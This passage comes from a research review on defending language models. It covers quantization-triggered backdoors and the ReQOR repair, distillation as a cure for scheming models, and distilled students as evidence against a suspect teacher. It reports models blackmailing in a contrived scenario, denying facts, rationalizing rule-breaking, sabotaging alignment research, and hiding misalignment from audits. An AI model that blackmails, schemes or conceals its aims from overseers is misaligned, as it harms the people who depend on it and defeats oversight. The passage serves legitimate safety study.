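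Seo and colleagues tested this attack on three models, one for each behavior. It succeeded 68.2% of the time with no defense, 58.7% with noise of size 0.001, 65.6% with QVec and 69.4% with QuantGuard. ReQOR reduced the rate to 6.9% with 32 directions and to 0.3% with all of them.

The other defenses failed because they all end with a value on the quantizer's grid, which the outliers have made too coarse. In the earlier example, an outlier of 14 makes the step 2, so a weight of 0.3 rounds to zero. Noise might change the weight to 0.301, and QVec with α = 0.3 changes it to 0.39, but both still round to zero. Reversing the rounding gives 2, which is nearly seven times too large. ReQOR adds its correction outside the grid, at higher precision, so it can restore most of what the lost weights contributed.

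The smaller version of ReQOR, with 32 directions, was less reliable on the largest model. That 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 22% of harmful requests in NF4 and 29% in FP4. *Widening the Gap* also reports success against AWQ, GPTQ and another family of GGUF formats, none of which Seo and colleagues tested.

### A benign full-precision model

ReQOR treats the full-precision model's calculations as correct, so it can help only if that model behaves well. The Gemma model that answered two thirds of harmful requests at full precision still answered 70.7% of them after 8-bit quantization and repair with all directions.

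The same limit applies to an ordinary backdoor with a trigger, because the full-precision model already has it. If B covers every direction, BBᵀ leaves the difference unchanged and the repair formula becomes

R(x) = Q(x) + F(x) − Q(x) = F(x).

A perfect repair therefore reproduces the full-precision model, including its response to the trigger. It could strengthen a backdoor that quantization had weakened. In Pandey and Ye's 4-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, it would restore both the accuracy and the attack success lost to rounding.

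EFRAP and QuantGuard also try to keep the quantized model's outputs close to the original's, which doesn't require removing such a backdoor. Adding noise isn't meant to preserve the original outputs, but ordinary backdoors have survived rounding to 8 bits and often to 4, which also disturbs weights throughout a network, so noise mild enough to preserve a model's abilities would probably leave them working too. Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both say their methods are not meant for ordinary backdoors.

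A backdoor that needs both quantization and a trigger is a harder case for ReQOR. The full-precision model is harmless, as ReQOR assumes, but the 50 harmless prompts don't contain the trigger. If the quantization errors that matter appear mainly when the trigger is present, the main directions on those prompts could miss them. Seo and colleagues tested only attacks that need no trigger, and they say an attacker might deliberately keep the differences small on harmless prompts.

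Even when ReQOR works, it suppresses the behavior without removing it. It leaves the quantized weights as the attacker prepared them and adds the correction as a separate component, so anyone who copies only the quantized weights gets the harmful model.

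## Distillation as a proposed cure for misaligned models

Repairs like ReQOR can't help when the full-precision model already has the unwanted behavior. Training can leave a model misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers don't want, even if nobody planted a backdoor. The developers then have no trigger to reconstruct and no clean version for comparison. If they discard the model, they also lose abilities that may have cost a great deal to train.

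In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way to keep a strong model's abilities without its bad disposition. Developers would take a weaker model that they trust and train it to imitate the strong model's work, choosing work that shows the abilities but not the disposition. The weaker model would be about as large as the strong one, because the aim is to make the model safer rather than cheaper.

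### Greenblatt's proposal

Developers usually train a base model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work. Suppose the second stage taught a model to reward hack (to score well by exploiting flaws in the grading), and this habit developed into scheming. Greenblatt would go back to the base model and teach it by imitation what reinforcement learning taught the first model:

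1. Fine-tune the strong model until it stops reward hacking on a chosen set of tasks. It may still be a schemer.
2. Record its work on those tasks.
3. Find and discard any reward hacks that remain.
4. Train the base model on the rest.

The developers could have filtered out reward hacks during the original training, but Greenblatt gives two reasons why that is harder. The model also learns something useful from many attempts that contain a partial reward hack, so discarding them makes it less capable. Reinforcement learning also rewards whatever gets past the filter, so the filter has to be much more reliable than one applied to finished work.

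The plan requires a starting model that isn't already misaligned, which Greenblatt thinks is a reasonable assumption for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025. The recorded work has to cover every ability the developers want to keep, which may take a huge number of examples. Most importantly, the bad disposition has to come from some part of the original training that isn't strictly needed for those abilities.

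Greenblatt describes several ways the plan could fail even if the student learns the abilities. The recorded work might contain bad behavior too subtle for reviewers to notice. For example, if the developers need the student to do alignment research, they may have to train it on the teacher's alignment research, which a scheming teacher could sabotage. Even flawless work might reveal enough about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure. Capable models might also tend to become schemers no matter how developers train them, a case that Greenblatt says "might be basically hopeless to handle".

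The second problem seems especially serious when the student is the teacher's own base model, because subliminal learning is then a risk. Anthropic reports that subliminal learning can transmit misalignment through data that looks completely benign. A student from another model family would mostly avoid this risk, though it might be harder to train to the same level.

Distillation might still help if it only partly succeeded, and the student learned to predict what a schemer would do without becoming one. Greenblatt imagines a student that in effect samples from many possible schemers, all of which act alike on the training tasks but differ elsewhere. Some would choose poor strategies and get caught. The developers could then train the student to imitate humans or a weaker trusted model, and restore its performance with a little reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning might bring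 the scheming back, because the most capable behavior the student knows how to imitate is a schemer's.

Greenblatt also suggests questioning the student during training. A weak student doesn't understand subtle sabotage at first, but it has to understand the sabotage before it can imitate it. At some point, the student may recognize that an example is harmful and still be honest enough to report it.

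Overall, Greenblatt calls techniques based on distillation "mildly to moderately promising" and says it is tricky to reason about how well they would work. Their main attraction is that copying the results of reinforcement learning into the original base model takes far less computation than the reinforcement learning itself, so developers could try many versions. Greenblatt is much less sure about copying what a model learned in pretraining, and doesn't know whether distillation could reproduce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the computation.

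### Forgetting that lasts

The closest experiment removes an ability rather than a disposition. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two small models from scratch, then tried to make each forget part of what it had learned. The first, with about 100 million parameters, was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and the aim was to remove its Korean. The second, with about 300 million, was trained on arithmetic, and the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

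The researchers first tested whether a model that behaves as if it lacks an ability has actually lost it. They trained a second model, called the oracle, without the unwanted material. They then fine-tuned the original model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the oracle's, even on the unwanted material, and trained a randomly initialized student to match the oracle too. When they retrained all three models on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps, the original model relearned it quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Two models can therefore give nearly identical outputs when only one of them still has the ability stored in its weights.

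Developers don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearning. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material. In the arithmetic model, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. The researchers then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the original mixture of training text. That mixture still included Korean text or multiplication problems, but the teacher's predictions for them contained almost no useful information.

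The students relearned the material much more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. To make the test demanding, the researchers tried ten learning rates and reported the one that restored the most ability at each point. The weakest result came from RMU, which left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the others. A poorly unlearned teacher seems to produce a student that is less resistant to relearning.

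The same team had less success in a preliminary test with simple children's stories. They made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, but the student relearned the skill easily. Removing those stories from the original training data would have prevented this, so the student must have picked up something from the teacher's probabilities that filtering would have kept out. Removing the material from the student's data might not be enough either, since Hinton and colleagues' student recognized handwritten 3s even though its training data contained none.

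### Trading computation for robustness

Training a new student from scratch costs about as much as the original training. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a partial version, UNDO, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much damage to do and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.2 give 0.2 − 0.012 = 0.188. Distillation continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the material it should keep. (Pang and colleagues' defense for image classifiers also damaged the suspect model before distilling it.)

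More damage makes the forgetting more durable but takes longer to repair. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the original training data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The researchers measured computation in training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, so the actual reduction is somewhat smaller. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

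The results were weaker on a model that people use. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. They could distill on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to train Gemma, so they had to keep the damage light.

| Damage (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
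| 0.6 | 0.25 |

The last score is no better than guessing. At α = 0.25, the model resisted relearning better than it did after unlearning alone, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers expect a company with the original data and more computation to do better, which is plausible but untested.

These experiments support one part of Greenblatt's hope by showing that a new student can match a teacher's outputs without acquiring everything stored in its weights. But unlearning requires examples of what the model should forget, and a schemer, unlike a model that knows Korean, avoids producing them. Korean is also fairly separate from English, whereas scheming relies on planning, predicting what people will do and understanding how developers test the model, all of which a useful student may need. Even separating multiplication from addition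 lowered the arithmetic model's accuracy by 8 points.

### Dispositions that pass through filtered data

The proposal depends heavily on choosing data that doesn't show the bad disposition. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* tests this with traits that arose in ordinary training. Some Gemini models express doubt that the year is 2026, and some resort to blackmail in a contrived scenario where they discover an executive's affair. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the public training data of Olmo, another model. The student acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. It didn't acquire them when the researchers used the answers already in the Olmo data, or answers from the Chinese models Kimi and GLM.

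The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. About 540 of the 10,000 involved roleplay, and replacing Gemini's answers to these with Olmo's stopped the blackmail. Removing the prompts altogether had almost no effect. The same was true of date confusion and the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Without examples for those situations, the student apparently relies on what it inferred from the rest of Gemini's answers.

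In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with public models. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in essentially every run.

| Student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super before distillation | 4.7% |
| Trained on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by a Qwen model | 8.7% |

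Most of the teacher's tendency to blackmail did not transfer to the student, even when the training data was unfiltered, which is mildly encouraging for distillation as a cure. But deleting 4.2% of the prompts did not lower the student's blackmail rate, and only training on another model's answers brought the rate close to its starting point. A smaller Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers almost never blackmailed, so transfer also depends on the student.

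In another of Conmy's tests, the teacher was a Qwen model that denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Training a Llama base model on Qwen's answers raised its denial rate from about 1% to about 35%, even though a filter had removed every example it flagged as sensitive in China. The filter had flagged only 4 of 20,000 examples. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from Gemma reduced the rate to about 5%, but this repair requires the developer to know which subject needs honest answers.

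Conmy also tried stricter filtering for negative emotion, which some Gemma models show when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. Deleting 1,988 examples instead of 1,011 lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from calling itself Gemma, but it still showed just as much distress. The student was therefore not simply imitating descriptions of Gemma from its pretraining data.

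Filtering out rule-breaking answers may not prevent transfer, because the training data may contain none. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a Qwen teacher trained to favor gambles, which sometimes made up reasons for breaking a rule against them. Students trained on its reasoning and answers learned to rationalize in the same way. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which the rules allowed either choice, so no answer broke a rule.

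The tasks probably also affect how far a bad disposition spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* that harmful examples don't spread misalignment evenly, and that the effect depends on the structure of the dataset and the difficulty of its tasks. Developers might therefore find tasks that transfer less of the disposition, but only if they can measure it in the student model.

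These experiments don't test Greenblatt's full plan. Nobody first trained the teachers to behave well on the distillation tasks, and some of the students came from other model families instead of the teacher's own base model. Still, the results are evidence against the simplest version, in which developers filter out the bad examples and trust the rest.

### Using the student as evidence

Distillation fails as a cure if the student inherits the teacher's misalignment, but that failure might help auditors detect the misalignment. *Incriminating Misaligned AI Models via Distillation*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes training a student on a suspect model's outputs and then auditing the student. The student may inherit the misalignment without the teacher's skill at concealing it.

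This is plausible if concealment takes more ability than the student has. A weaker student with the same aims might mistake an audit for a real opportunity and misbehave. But the student can't be too weak. Conmy tried a Llama student with 3 billion parameters, and many of its answers in the blackmail scenario were incoherent, so its low blackmail rate is weak evidence about its disposition.

SebastianP, a LessWrong user working on the idea, thinks laypeople might find it moderately convincing that a model trained to imitate the suspect model turned evil, although subliminal learning complicates the explanation. SebastianP doubts that this would persuade a company's leaders. But safety researchers who found the evidence credible could stop trusting the suspect model's research, tighten their controls on the model and look harder for direct evidence.

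Misalignment may be hard to transfer to a student from another model family. SebastianP reports that framing the training conversations as coming from a misaligned model did not strengthen the transfer. A student with the same base model as the teacher would be more likely to inherit the misalignment, but a developer may not have a suitable base model that is too weak to lie well.

### False positives

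The student could also become misaligned for reasons unrelated to the teacher's aims. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the teacher is misaligned, and that a misaligned teacher produces an openly misaligned student half the time. If an aligned teacher does so 1% of the time, a misaligned student raises the probability that the teacher is misaligned from 10% to 85%. If an aligned teacher does so 5% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. At that 5% rate, if the developers run ten independent distillations and count any misaligned student as evidence, the probability rises only to 22%, because an aligned teacher would produce at least one misaligned student 40% of the time. SebastianP agrees that running many distillations makes the problem worse.

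According to a reply on Redwood Research's blog, an aligned teacher is "pretty unlikely" to produce a misaligned student. SebastianP proposes two safeguards. The first is to look only for explicit misalignment, such as advocating the death of all humanity, which seems hard to produce by accident. The second is to train another student on a trusted model's outputs and check that it stays aligned.

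The second safeguard would catch problems caused by the training procedure, but would miss some caused by flaws in the teacher's work. A teacher that reward hacks but has no hidden aims might write flawed code that makes its student misaligned on other subjects, as Dubiński and colleagues' poisonous recipes did. The trusted model's student would stay aligned because its data lacked the flaws. The developers would then wrongly conclude that the teacher was a schemer, although they would have found a real problem with its outputs.

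### Can both proposals fail?

Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026) combines the proposals. If the misalignment transfers, the developers might get a model whose misalignment is easier to demonstrate, and if it doesn't, they might get a capable and benign replacement. A third outcome is also possible.

| What the student inherits | Result of an audit | As a replacement | As evidence about the teacher |
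|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities only | Passes | Safe | Misses the misalignment |
| Abilities and misalignment | Fails | Unsafe, but visibly so | Reveals the misalignment |
| Abilities, misalignment and concealment | Passes | Unsafe | Misses the misalignment |

An auditor cannot tell the first and third rows apart. This is most worrying when distillation is used as a cure, because a student capable enough to replace the teacher may also be capable enough to hide what it inherited. When distillation is used to incriminate the teacher, developers can deliberately choose a weaker student. Developers also learn little about the teacher when the student passes an audit. In the invented example with a 5% false positive rate, a pass lowers the probability that the teacher is misaligned only from 10% to 5.5%.

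A relearning test could help separate the first row from the third. The developers would distill a second student from a trusted teacher on the same prompts, then briefly train both students toward the bad behavior. If the suspect model's student learned it no faster than the trusted teacher's student, that would be evidence that distillation had worked as a cure. The comparison would be stronger after a little reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, because Greenblatt fears that scheming might return at that stage.

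Testing whether distillation can incriminate a misaligned model requires a different experiment, in which the teacher has a known bad goal and passes audits by hiding it. The proposal would gain support if its student failed the same audits while a trusted model's student passed. Some of the AuditBench models might serve as teachers, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to admit their behaviors.

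The teachers tested so far didn't hide much. Gemma blackmailed openly, and Qwen denied facts to anyone who asked. These experiments show that dispositions can pass to a student through filtered data, but not whether concealment passes too. Incrimination depends on the transfer of dispositions, and the cure has to prevent it. In one result from Google DeepMind, students blackmailed more often than the teachers they imitated. This could mean that the disposition transferred without the concealment, but there is no sign that those teachers were hiding a tendency to blackmail, and the students may have had less training against it.
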